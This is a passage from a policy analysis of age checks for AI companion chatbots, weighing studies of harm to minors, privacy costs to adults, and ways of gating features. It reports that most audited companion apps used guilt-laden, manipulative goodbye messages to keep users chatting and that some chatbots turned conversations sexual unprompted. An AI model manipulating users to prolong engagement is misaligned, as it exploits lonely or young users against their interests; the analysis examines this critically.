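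The same forums contain a lot of praise. Users tried out pronouns in chat before using them with people, or rehearsed telling a crush how they felt. Some described painful experiences through fictional scenes because talking about them directly was too hard. Several supported limits on sexual material for younger users but objected to losing everything else. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor.

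These accounts are good evidence of what can happen, but they do not reliably show how often it happens. The keyword search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and the researchers prompted the model that extracted the quotations to prioritise dependence. Reddit users are also unrepresentative, and nobody verified their ages. The accounts also do not establish cause, since a teenager who neglects sleep for a chatbot may already have been depressed. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore make no claims about prevalence or cause.

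### Studies that come closer to cause

Researchers can get nearer to cause by following the same people over time, or by assigning them to different conditions at random.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later. Those who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after adjusting for how they felt at the start. These findings fit the theory that chatbots displace friends.

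The effect was small, however. A user whose engagement was one standard deviation above average at the start scored 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later through continued use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey. The study also measured in-person contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have reduced in-person contact rather than the reverse. It is evidence of a modest average risk to users of the service, but does little to show whether minors face a greater risk.

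Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each child read two short conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In the warm version, the chatbot used phrases such as "I've got your back". In the other, it gave similar advice but stated that AI does not have feelings. Children felt closer to the warm version (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children.

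Because the children read both versions in random order, the difference in closeness comes from the chatbot's style. The finding about unhappy children is only a correlation, and reading a 175-word script is very different from months of private conversation. The experiment supports the sponsors' claim that warm language builds attachment, especially in children who are struggling, but it doesn't show whether that attachment later harms them.

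Evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, a ban could lead to deaths. But the survey had no comparison group, and people the app had harmed or disappointed would have been less likely to still be using it.

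*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against some lawmakers' claim that companions are inherently addictive. However, three weeks is too short to reveal a slow withdrawal from friends, and people who accept a researcher's assignment may differ from those who seek out a companion themselves.

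This evidence is enough to answer the question about the aim. Chatbots have exposed minors to sexual content, some teenagers describe serious dependence, and the worst alleged outcome is death. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that companionship harms the typical teenager who uses it.

### Vulnerable adults

Critics of age checks can point to a good deal of evidence that age is only a rough guide to who is at risk. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 12% of teenagers in Pew's earlier survey. Common Sense Media's fact sheet lists seven lawsuits against OpenAI as evidence of harm, and most of them concern adults. One of the group's policy staff told Pluribus News that these tools manipulate users of any age, though with greater effect on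 the young.

Loneliness may be a better guide than age, but the evidence on it is mixed. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large study of Japanese adults found the strongest link between companion use and well-being among the loneliest people, while other work ties intensive use and weak human support to lower well-being. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely, but that among those users, the more dependent were lonelier. A service that cut off lonely people would therefore exclude many who seem to benefit.

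Even if access should depend on age, 18 may be the wrong cutoff. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked New York's governor to veto the bill and argued for a limit of 13. ITIF opposes age checks but accepts that children are worse than adults at telling what is real from what is imagined, and that they generally do not fully understand long-term consequences until about 15 or 16. By that account, a 17-year-old has more in common with an adult than with a 12-year-old. None of the studies of harm described here compares minors with adults, so they cannot show what the cutoff should be.

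Supporters of age limits can reasonably reply that the law uses age as a rough guide to maturity in many areas, such as alcohol and driving, because testing each person would be slow and arbitrary. Testing for vulnerability would also be far more intrusive than asking whether someone is over 18, because an operator would have to analyse adults' conversations or ask about their mental health to find out who is depressed or isolated.

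Age also matters because a liberal society usually lets adults knowingly choose a chatbot relationship that is bad for them. It gives a 13-year-old less freedom, partly because of the developmental differences that the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patients' and families' organisation, cites in New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

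This reply justifies treating minors differently where the issue is choice, but not leaving adults exposed to things nobody would choose, such as a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user. Fixing those problems for everyone protects vulnerable adults as well as minors.

### Measures that need no age check

Since November 2025, New York has required companion operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in any user and direct that user to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. California and several other states have similar rules. Because these protocols respond to signs of danger rather than to age, they work for both a suicidal 15-year-old who entered a false birth date and a suicidal 40-year-old, which no age check can do.

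A crisis protocol can fail to detect a user in distress. Some of the teenagers in the Reddit study found it easier to express panic through a roleplay scene than to describe it directly. A system that looks for plain statements of intent could miss them, and one that reacts to every dark storyline would keep interrupting people who are writing fiction. A referral may also achieve little if the user ignores it. California's SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many referral notices they issue, but that count doesn't measure whether anyone sought help. A crisis protocol also does nothing about dependence that builds over months without a crisis.

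A service that removes all sexual content no longer has that reason to check users' ages. General assistants can do this without losing much. On a companion service, turning sexual content off by default would help the many users, of any age, who complain about conversations turning sexual when they don't want them to, provided the model follows the setting.

Turning sexual content off by default would not stop a teenager who wants sexual roleplay from switching it on. Without an age check, the switch is a form of self-declaration, as weak as ticking a box to confirm one's age. A default setting therefore postpones the check until a user asks for sexual content, so users who never ask are not checked. To avoid age checks entirely, the service would have to deny sexual content to adults as well.

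An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used manipulative messages when a user said goodbye, and that these messages made people stay longer. They included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes related designs, such as chatbots that appear to need a daily visit and features that unlock only with frequent use.

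Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that no companion express jealousy, neediness or distress when its user leaves, and few adults would miss that behavior. They also recommend that all users be able to inspect, delete or reset their companion's memories. Operators can make both changes without knowing anyone's age.

Such limits would probably reduce the guilt that teenagers describe, but they would not prevent attachment, since a listener who is always available and remembers everything is attractive even without any pressure. An operator could go further and give every user the plain style from Kim's experiment, which lowered emotional closeness. The children rated its advice somewhat less helpful on average (3.88 against 4.29), although the researchers describe the two styles as similarly helpful. But the plain style would remove most of the product for an adult who chose a companion for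 its warmth. ITIF makes a related point about rules against flattery, arguing that affirming language is hard to define and that many users want it.

Parental controls can limit time, filter content and switch off notifications, and they let a family keep what helps a particular child. With ITIF's child flag, adults without children would not have to do anything. The flag reveals age, but only for children whose parents set it.

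The main gap in ITIF's system is that it relies on parents, who can't manage chatbot use they don't know about. About half of the parents in Pew's survey thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers did. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of children had never talked with a parent about using AI safely, and only a third of those who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot had told a trusted adult. Under ITIF's system, a service would treat a child without a flag as an adult, whereas New York treats anyone who hasn't proved they are an adult as a child.

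Some children also have good reasons to keep their chatbot conversations private from their parents. ITIF warns against requiring companies to collect chat logs for parents to read, because young people use chatbots to discuss sexuality, health and relationships that they may not feel safe raising at home. Time limits and content filters are less of a threat to that privacy, so operators can let parents control settings without showing them the conversations.

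### Where an age check still adds protection

A service can use all of these measures at once, and doing so would address much of the documented harm without asking anyone's age. An age check would then add protection only where a feature is risky for minors and removing it for everyone would take away something adults value.

Guilt-laden farewells do not warrant an age check, because adults lose nothing if platforms remove them for everyone. Explicit sexual roleplay does warrant one, because many adults want it, there is wide agreement that minors should not have it, and a setting that anyone can change will not keep minors out. Platforms then need to choose a method that works without burdening adults too much. Teenagers will get round some checks, which weakens the case for an intrusive method more than for a light one.

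The decision is hardest for romance and friendship without sexual content. Adults value them, so removing them for everyone would be a loss. The risk to minors is plausible, and warm language does draw in children who are already struggling. But the average harm researchers have measured is small, some teenagers report dependence while others report help, and limits on pressuring users and safeguards for crises would reduce some of the danger. A check on every user before any friendly conversation is therefore much harder to justify than a check before sexual roleplay. The case for a check is stronger for young children than for 17-year-olds.

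A lawmaker can still choose the stricter rule as a precaution. Waiting for proof is risky when the feared outcome is a child's death, and researchers took years to study social media properly. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, praised New York's legislators for refusing to "let Big Tech write the rules" in the meantime. But lawmakers have to weigh the losses a precaution could cause against those it could prevent. The British government lost the marriage-visa case partly because it had counted losses on only one side. Supporters of a ban on companions for under-18s have yet to estimate how many teenagers would lose support that was helping them.

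## What a demand for proof costs adult users

The few minutes an age check takes are a small part of the burden on adults. They must also hand over information that could leak, and those who can't or won't comply lose the service. Researchers have measured these effects more often for pornography and social media than for AI companions, so part of the evidence comes from those services.

### How companion users talk about ID checks

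Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, examined how people discuss privacy on Reddit forums about companion and romantic chatbots. They began with 21 apps from earlier research and looked for others through web searches. Dropping inactive and unrelated forums left 79. They searched these for terms such as "privacy policy", "third-party", "memory" and "delete account", and found 2,909 posts made between 7 November 2024 and 7 November 2025.

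The researchers then read 100 randomly chosen posts and drew up labels for the concerns they found, such as excessive data collection, model training and indefinite retention, plus one for unrelated posts. ChatGPT helped apply the labels, and a researcher checked every final decision on whether a post was relevant. The team summarised the posts under each label and sorted the summaries into four themes by when the concern mattered most to a user: joining an app, confiding in it, working out what the company does with the data, and trying to leave.

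The theme about joining, "disproportionate entry requirements", covers ID uploads, selfie checks, mistaken age flags, and demands for a phone number or email address. Users found these demands excessive for what they had come to do. One complained of having to "give my personal information just to talk to imaginary characters". Another warned that nobody can "get a new sensitive ID at the drop of a hat" after a breach. A third mocked a platform's attempt at reassurance: "'Non-invasive' tools, and then it says 'facial scan'."

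Users also objected to requests other than age checks. One had been excited to try a companion until it asked to connect to their email account, which they thought a companion had no need to see. Users seem to object to any request that doesn't fit the relationship, whatever its purpose.

The problem is worse because someone who uploads a passport at sign-up can't yet know what they will confide six months later. Azam and colleagues found that people who stay with a companion come to treat the chats as a kind of diary, so the most sensitive disclosures often come long after they join. They therefore want companies to add protections as use deepens, and to avoid silently turning identity checks into "conditions for relational participation".

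The study cannot show how common these reactions are. The search terms selected posts about privacy, and users who uploaded a licence without concern had little reason to write one. Reddit also lets people discuss a stigmatised relationship under a pseudonym, so its forums probably attract users who care more than most about anonymity. The total of 2,909 posts includes irrelevant ones that were later filtered out. Even on these forums, not everyone objected. One commenter had handed over their ID "well over a dozen times already" and thought that once more would change nothing.

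*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own AI romances. Over that period, discussion moved away from intimacy and towards platform rules, technical faults and real-world consequences. Complaints about entry requirements fit that trend, although people are probably more likely to post when a company has just changed something they liked.

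### Why an ID request fits a bank better than a roleplay

Azam and colleagues explain the complaints using contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than that it stays secret. Those norms cover the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Telling the employer would violate the patient's privacy, even though the information is the same.

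Bank customers use their legal names. The bank has to know whose money it holds, the law requires it to check, and customers expect it to keep a record, so asking for a passport is appropriate there.

In a private roleplay, the user is often pretending to be someone else. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu et al., 2026), an analysis of 22,374 Reddit discussions about Character.AI, describes the service as a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people try out social roles and express emotions through invented personas. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He et al., 2026) reports interviews with 17 adults who had or had had an AI partner. For many of them, playing a character was a natural way to protect their identity. One gave his AI partner a mixture of true and invented details, and said it would be scary if the chatbot suddenly called him by his real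 name.

Users of AI companion platforms normally share feelings and fantasies but not their legal names. If the company that stores the roleplay also receives a scan of a user's passport, it can read those fantasies knowing who wrote them. The same user may be comfortable showing that passport to a bank.

The theory does not rule out asking about age. Bars and cinemas have long asked young-looking customers to show that they are old enough, and few people find that strange. By that analogy, it is reasonable for an erotic roleplay service to know that a user is over 18, but not to know the user's name. The analogy is weaker for friendly conversation without sexual content, where even asking about age may seem out of place.

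The existing norms may themselves be bad. Companion apps developed them within a few years, when many of the apps checked nobody's age, and those norms left children in sexual conversations. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a break with established norms counts against a new practice, but its defenders can still justify it by showing that it serves the values of the setting better. Protecting minors could be such a justification. Defenders of document checks would then have to explain why they need the whole document when a confirmation of age would do, which is much the same as the proportionality question about less intrusive means.

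Norms also change with practice. The commenter who had shown ID more than a dozen times was already used to it, and if more websites require documents, fewer people may find the request odd. The checks would then be easier to accept, but a document would reveal just as much as before.

### Support in principle and reluctance in person

Most people like the idea of age checks. In a survey of 9,750 American adults in May and June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 78% wanted social media companies to require users to verify their age, up from 71% in 2023. In Britain, YouGov found 75% support for checks on websites with pornographic or potentially harmful material, although only 31% thought the checks would be effective at keeping children away from pornography.

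More people support age checks than expect to comply with them. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness* reports a poll of 2,196 people in August 2025, days after the Act's new checks began. Although 69% supported checks on platforms that may host harmful content, only 48% said they would be likely to submit proof of age to use a website. The figure was 37% for social media, 19% for dating apps and 14% for pornography.

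Lueks and colleagues cite the dating figure as evidence that many adults endorse checks for others but balk at them for themselves. The gap is smaller than it looks because the figure includes people who don't use dating apps. The full charts in Ipsos' *Online Safety Act* (2025) show that 40% of respondents said they never used dating apps, and 40% said the same of pornography sites. Among users, about 32% would be likely to comply for dating apps and 23% for pornography sites, which are still minorities. Ipsos did not ask about companions, but these two services are probably the closest to them in what they reveal about a person.

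Someone can, without hypocrisy, think that pornography sites should check ages and still be unwilling to give any of them a copy of their passport.

What people say in a poll may also differ from what they do. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested actual behaviour in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. Through advertisements on Reddit, Meta's platforms and an adult advertising network, they recruited 1,635 people in the United States to watch clips from R-rated romantic films. Before the clips, each participant had to prove their age to AgeGuardian, a seemingly independent company that the researchers had invented. They randomly assigned the verification method each person saw. No photograph or document left the participant's device.

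Almost everyone (99%) ticked a box to confirm their age. With facial age estimation, 51% completed the check. With a government ID, 23% did, and 18% did if they also had to show that they were the person on the document.

The researchers told some participants in the ID group that AgeGuardian would use their data only for age verification, and 24% of them completed the check. Others also read a promise that the company would delete their identifying information, and 27% completed it. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification* (2026), a conference presentation of the experiment, gives participants' reasons. One did not want a government ID "tied to what I watch online", and another never trusted what companies say about deleting records.

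The table sets these results beside the British poll and an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues describe.

| Method | Britons likely to use it (Ipsos) | Australians comfortable with it (Lueks and colleagues) | Americans who completed it (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box | Not asked | Not reported | 99% |
| Email address | 56% | Not reported | 86% |
| Face scan | 43% | About 38% (face or voice) | 51% |
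| Official photo ID | 40% | About two-thirds | 23% |
| Digital wallet or age token | 24% (wallet) | Highest of all methods (token) | Not tested |
| Credit card | 18% | About 16% | Not tested |
| Tracking online activity | Not asked | About 16% | Not tested |

The rows for ID and face scans conflict. Lueks and colleagues also contradict themselves about the Australian survey, later writing that people were more comfortable with a facial estimate than with giving an ID document. They cite an American survey in which two-thirds of people were uncomfortable uploading an ID to a social media company. Much of the disagreement may come from who receives the data, as contextual integrity would predict. A person who is happy to show an ID card in general may refuse to send it to a particular company. In the experiment, where an unfamiliar firm presented participants with an actual upload button, face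 scans did better than documents.

In the Australian survey, every age group rated age tokens the most comfortable method. However, only 24% of Britons said they were likely to use a digital identity wallet, one of the places a person might keep such a token. People may like the idea of proving their age without giving their name but still distrust the unfamiliar tool that does it.

Email did well in the experiment even though it involved a far-reaching search. Goldman's *More Data on Online Age Authentication Balk Rates* reports that the notice to participants described an analysis of linked employers, mortgages, credit cards and consumer behaviour, but participants only had to type an address. People seem to react more to what they have to hand over than to what the checker does with it, so designers should not assume that a method with a high completion rate respects privacy.

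The experiment's percentages would probably not carry over to a companion service, though its ranking of the methods is more reliable. Goldman, a law professor who opposes mandatory checks, notes that the participants were only trying to join a study. A user who has had a companion for several years has much more to lose by refusing. The consent form also said that the researchers had misrepresented part of the study, which may have made people suspicious. On the other hand, a history of sexual or therapeutic conversations is more sensitive than a film clip, which could push refusals up.

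Adults who refuse a check may also go elsewhere. *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (Lucy Faithfull Foundation, January 2026) reports a British poll in which 45% of pornography users had visited sites that did not comply with the age-check rules. The poll doesn't show how many did so to avoid a check. If companion users did the same, some would end up with operators that also ignore rules on protecting suicidal users, so a strict check could leave those adults less safe than before.

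### Adults who cannot prove their age, and adults who fear exposure

Some adults are willing to prove their age but can't. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults have no driving licence or similar photo ID. A companion service that accepted only such ID would shut out the same share of its adult users if they resembled the American adult population. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are among the most likely to lack an accepted document. Older people, some of whom use companions because they are lonely, may have one but struggle to upload it.

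A second method helps only if it works for people the first one excludes. Banks can verify age, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, KGI (2026), notes that a significant fraction of adults have no bank account. Many of them probably have no licence either. Facial estimation requires a device with a camera but no documents. Lueks and colleagues warn of a tiered system in which some citizens prove their age while giving up little privacy, foreign visitors have to reveal much more, and others cannot get in at all. A rule that requires several methods should therefore require at least one that works for people with neither documents nor a bank account.

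Other adults risk having somebody find out what they asked a chatbot. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health, gender and sexual health. One participant had asked a chatbot about gender transition and sexual orientation because they were still in the closet. Another, a lesbian in a rural, religious area, said she would be much more comfortable asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary than asking people who might be biased.

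Some people in the same survey stayed away for fear of exposure. A transgender man who otherwise liked chatbots would not discuss his gender with one, in case the government was tracking transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff", but said he tried not to leave a record. Only a third of the transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who use a chatbot to escape scrutiny also stand to lose the most if the record gets out.

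This small survey of paid, English-speaking volunteers covered chatbots in general. It had no questions about age checks, so it doesn't show how many participants would refuse one. The answers do show what kind of information an ID check could link to a name.

Ma, He and colleagues heard similar fears from people with AI partners. Eleven of their 17 interviewees worried that others might see their conversations, especially friends, family and colleagues. One imagined a leak exposing men who had discovered through a companion that they were gay, and whose parents or wives did not know. A married woman had bought rings engraved with words from her AI partner and avoided wearing them when her husband was home. Another interviewee observed that American law protects confidences between spouses from compelled testimony but does not extend that protection to conversations with a chatbot.

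Someone in that position might recover from a leak of chats under a nickname, but might not if a passport were attached. Collecting documents therefore puts some users at greater risk than others, and averaging the loss of privacy across all users would hide the worst cases.

### Whether proof costs more in a relationship

The evidence so far suggests an argument for judging entry conditions on companion services more strictly than similar conditions elsewhere:

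1. People confide in a companion because they feel unobserved.
2. A demand for proof ties a legal identity to the record of what they confide, either in fact or in the user's belief.
3. An attached user cannot freely refuse the demand, because refusal ends the relationship.
4. Therefore, an entry condition burdens adults more in relational use than in most other settings, and needs a stronger justification.

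The conclusion counts against requiring a check, but a strong enough reason could still justify one. Critics can also dispute each step of the argument.

Several of the people Ma, He and colleagues interviewed confided in AI companions even though they knew or suspected that the company could read their chats. Some trusted the company, and others had given up on privacy. Fear of exposure to people they knew was more common than fear of the company. Most seem to care mainly that nobody in their own life is listening.

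The best reply to this claim is that subscribers have already given somebody a card number, usually with a name, and many confide anyway. If having a name on file were enough to silence people, companies would struggle to sell subscriptions to romantic chatbots. Ofcom (2022) found in research on pornography that people were more willing to verify their age if they were already creating an account or subscribing to a creator, and that they preferred a credit card as proof for paid content. In contrast, 18% of Britons told Ipsos they would be likely to use a credit card as proof of age on websites in general. People expect to use a card when they buy something, so they give up little by letting the same card confirm their age.

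This reply holds for subscribers, as long as the operator asks for nothing beyond the payment they already make, but not for people on free accounts, some of whom may avoid paying to keep the service off their bank statements. It also doesn't justify asking subscribers for a passport, which reveals much more than a card. None of these studies compared what users confided before and after a check, so nobody knows how much a check would inhibit them.

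Proof of age does not always tie a user's identity to their chats. With a properly designed age token or outside check, the company holding the chats never receives a name. The chats themselves may still identify the user. Most of the people Ma, He and colleagues interviewed had told their AI partners personal details, including where they lived, their jobs and their medical conditions. A determined reader could sometimes work out who the user was from those details, so an identity document adds less risk than it first appears to. It does remove all doubt about who the user is, though, and it lets anyone who obtains the file search it by name.

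Promises about data handling made no significant difference to behaviour in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, so an operator that keeps proof of age separate from chats and says so in a line of text should expect many users not to believe it. An adult who leaves because of an unfounded fear still loses the companion, and that loss should be weighed against the benefits of age checks. A company can reduce the loss and keep age checks by choosing a method in which users can see that they hand over nothing that identifies them. Australians said they were comfortable with age tokens, which suggests that this could work better than reassurance.

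Attachment doesn't make it impossible to refuse verification. In the Reddit study, one user who admitted to being "very addicted" planned to leave if the platform asked for ID, a direct counterexample to the claim that attached users cannot freely refuse. A teenager in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues also quit rather than verify by face.

Attachment to a companion makes an ID check harder to refuse. One person Ma, He and colleagues interviewed described a choice between her AI partner and her privacy, and said she would choose the partner "every single day". Her consent to an ID check would be little evidence that she found it reasonable. Similarly, under European data protection law, consent does not count as freely given if a person cannot refuse without detriment. A shopper who dislikes one wine merchant's age check can buy the same bottle elsewhere, but an attached user can't get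 the same companion from another company, at least not with its memories intact.

What adults lose by refusing to prove their age also depends on the law. Under the GUARD Act, they would lose the companion entirely. In New York, they would keep a chatbot without the romance or the long-term memory, which for many users would also end the relationship. This part of the argument hardly applies to new users, who have no relationship to lose.

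Defenders of checks can argue that attachment is a reason for protection, because a regulator should be concerned if people will hand over a passport rather than leave a product. That is a good argument for protecting minors, who may become attached before they can judge what they are getting into. It doesn't show that a check benefits attached adults. Those who pass return to the same companion, just as attached as before, so they bear the burden of the check for other people's benefit.

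The extra burden therefore varies widely among adults. It is heavy for someone who has spent two years in a relationship with an AI companion, on a free account under an invented name, and whose app suddenly requires a driving licence. A new subscriber whose phone confirms only that they are over 18 gives up little more than a customer buying wine.

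## Choosing what to restrict and when to ask

Before choosing how to check age, an operator has to decide which parts of the service require a check and when users see it. These decisions can matter more to adults than the method does. A face scan required to open an app turns away far more people than the same scan required only for an optional erotic mode.

### Four scopes

An age check on the whole service is the simplest to run because the operator doesn't have to decide which conversations count as romantic, or read any of them to find out who is a child. JanitorAI, a site for roleplay with AI characters, does this in three countries. According to its *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK*, anyone connecting from an internet address in one of those countries must pass a one-time check, and nothing changes for users elsewhere.

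This scope suits a product that is adult throughout. On a service where most of the conversation is harmless, it is too restrictive, because adults who refuse the age check lose all access, as do teenagers who were getting some help from the service. It also relies entirely on the check at entry, so a child who gets in on a parent's phone meets no second barrier unless the operator keeps filters running inside the service. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends filtering users' prompts partly as a backup for that case in its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

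A teenager in Sydney can also get around checks that depend on location by using a VPN, software that makes a connection seem to come from another country. Chub AI, another roleplay service, showed Australians who searched for certain characters a message that ended "Please use a VPN". The regulator eSafety says in *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* that it expects operators to detect VPNs.

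A feature gate leaves the service open and requires proof of age only for risky features. How well this works depends on how easily the operator can separate the feature from the rest of the service. Long-term memory is easy to lock without reading any messages, since the software either carries notes from one conversation to the next or it doesn't. Explicit text is harder to separate because the same model writes both explicit and innocent replies, so the operator needs a filter that checks what the chatbot writes to every user who hasn't proved their age.

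In mid-2025 the companion service Nomi did not check its main model's output for pornography, and Chub AI checked none of its models' output. Nomi had seven staff, none dedicated to safety. For a company that small, checking every user's age on entry may well be cheaper than reliably restricting explicit content within the service, so it has a financial reason to ask more adults for proof of age than the risk warrants.

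Romance is even harder to separate. Nomi users choose a relationship when they create a companion, and the options include friendship, romance, mentor and custom, according to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*. An operator could put the age gate at that menu. But a user who picks friendship can start flirting, and the chatbot may flirt back. It may also turn sexual unprompted, as some chatbots did in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected. A gate at the menu therefore works only if the model keeps to the chosen role.

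A protected default gives everyone a version suitable for minors until they prove they are adults. New York's feature list will in effect require this. By 2025, Character.AI had built an under-18 version with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour's use. But the company relied on app store ratings or the age users gave, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 could get the adult version. Under a protected default, the teenager would also have to prove that age.

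Under a protected default, adults lose access to restricted features until they prove their age. Many users of a general assistant might never notice, but nearly every adult on a romantic companion service would have to unlock those features, so the effect there would be close to requiring an age check for the whole service.

The remaining option is to ask for proof of age only when something suggests that the user is a minor. Anthropic does this with its assistant Claude, which is for adults only. Users confirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that if the company detects signs that a user is a minor, it disables the account until the user passes an age check by an outside firm. OpenAI keeps such ChatGPT accounts open but moves them to a version for teenagers.

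Operators that wait for signals can act on what users reveal, such as a remark during roleplay that they are underage. However, new users have revealed nothing yet, and teenagers can learn what not to mention. An adult writing a story set in a school may also look like a pupil. Chai, another companion service, told eSafety that it avoids analysing users' moods because that is "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Guessing ages from roleplay would have much the same problem.

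A signal also achieves little if the check that follows it is weak. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which fined Replika's developer Luka, describes a system the company said it designed in 2023. Software would detect users who said they were under 18 and make them reconfirm their age at the sign-up screen. That screen asked for a date of birth, so a child who had just mentioned being 14 could have got back into the chat by entering an adult's date of birth.

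### Drawing a line around companionship in a general assistant

In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 8% had used a companion service, while 79% had used a companion or a general assistant. Of that 79%, 22% had chatted with the AI about their feelings or life challenges. That is about 17% of all the children surveyed, roughly twice the share who had used a companion, so a rule limited to companion products would miss many of the children who have these conversations.

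Extending the rule to general assistants requires deciding which of their conversations count as companionship, and every method has problems. Lawmakers can sort products by purpose. ITIF objected that the CHAT Act, a US Senate bill, would have treated ChatGPT, Claude and Siri as companions, but it welcomed a revised version from July 2026 that sorts chatbots into tiers. Tiers keep a homework tool free of rules meant for companions, but a teenager who confides in that tool every night then goes without the protection of those rules.

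Sorting by topic is worse. ITIF asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation". A filter that treated it as one would require a closeted user to prove their age as soon as they raised the subject.

Lawmakers can also choose which chatbots to restrict by how they interact with users, as New York does, but warm replies and helpful ones are often hard to tell apart. The Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier draft of the state's bill would have banned first-person pronouns, so a shopping assistant could not have said "I found three options for you". The draft's rule against unprompted questions about emotions would have stopped a mental health tool from asking "How are you feeling?", and its limit on memory could have affected accessibility settings.

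There is also no obvious moment when ordinary help turns into companionship. Someone might ask an assistant to help word an email to a former partner, return the next day for advice on the reply, and be saying good night to it by the end of the month. The user would find a demand for proof arbitrary at any point in that sequence.

Restricting features that operators build deliberately is more workable. Nomi, for example, has a setting that lets a companion message the user unprompted, perhaps to describe something it "did" while they were away. Operators can turn this setting on or off, as they can a menu of romantic partners or a persona designed to profess love, so they can require an age check for any of these features without interpreting anyone's conversation.

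This line doesn't cover attachment to a plain assistant, which many users felt for GPT-4o. An age check isn't the only remedy. For social media services with companion features, eSafety accepts either age checks or strong safety guardrails, depending on which is appropriate. In a general assistant, guardrails for everyone will usually be better, because the operator can't predict which conversations would need an age check.

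### How many adults each scope asks

The table uses invented figures for a service with 1,000,000 accounts, 900,000 of them belonging to adults. In this example, 30% of the adults want explicit roleplay, and a system for spotting minors wrongly flags 3% of adults. On a general assistant, 5% of adults would want to unlock the protected default, compared with 80% on a romantic companion service. The table also assumes that everyone asked for proof supplies it.

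| Scope | Adults asked for proof | What the operator must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service | 900,000 | Nothing beyond the proof itself |
| Feature gate on explicit text | 270,000 | The chatbot's replies on the other 730,000 accounts |
| Protected default, general assistant | 45,000 | The chatbot's replies on the other 955,000 accounts |
| Protected default, romantic companion | 720,000 | The chatbot's replies on the other 280,000 accounts |
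| Flagged accounts only | 27,000 | The behaviour of all 1,000,000 users |

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, about half the participants did not complete a face scan. If half the adults asked to verify here refused, a check on the whole service would shut out 450,000. The feature gate would block 135,000 from explicit roleplay but still let them chat. Checking only flagged accounts would affect 13,500, who would lose either the account, as with Claude, or only its adult features, as with ChatGPT.

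The flagging system clearly does best if refusals are the only measure, but it does so by monitoring every user. The 873,000 adults it never flags are not asked for proof, and many may not realise that software has been estimating their age from their behaviour, which may include intimate conversations. Reducing requests for proof can mean more monitoring, and a designer who counts only the requests will overlook the loss of privacy.

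The feature gate also involves observing users, but less closely than age prediction does. A filter can check a piece of text and then discard it, whereas an age predictor estimates a user's age from their history and has to keep that estimate up to date.

Operators can answer that they already process every message. Under Replika's *Privacy Policy*, automated systems, and staff where necessary, look for signs of a crisis in users' messages. The company groups its age checks with these safety measures and lists messages among the data it may use for them. An age predictor therefore adds less processing to such a service than it would to one that analysed no messages. But unlike crisis detection, which is meant to help the person whose messages are read, age prediction gives an adult user no benefit.

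How closely an operator monitors users also depends on the signals it uses. A system that reacts only when users state their age is much less intrusive than one that analyzes how they write. ITIF reports that OpenAI's signals include how long an account has existed and what times of day its owner is active, which reveal less than the text of a conversation.

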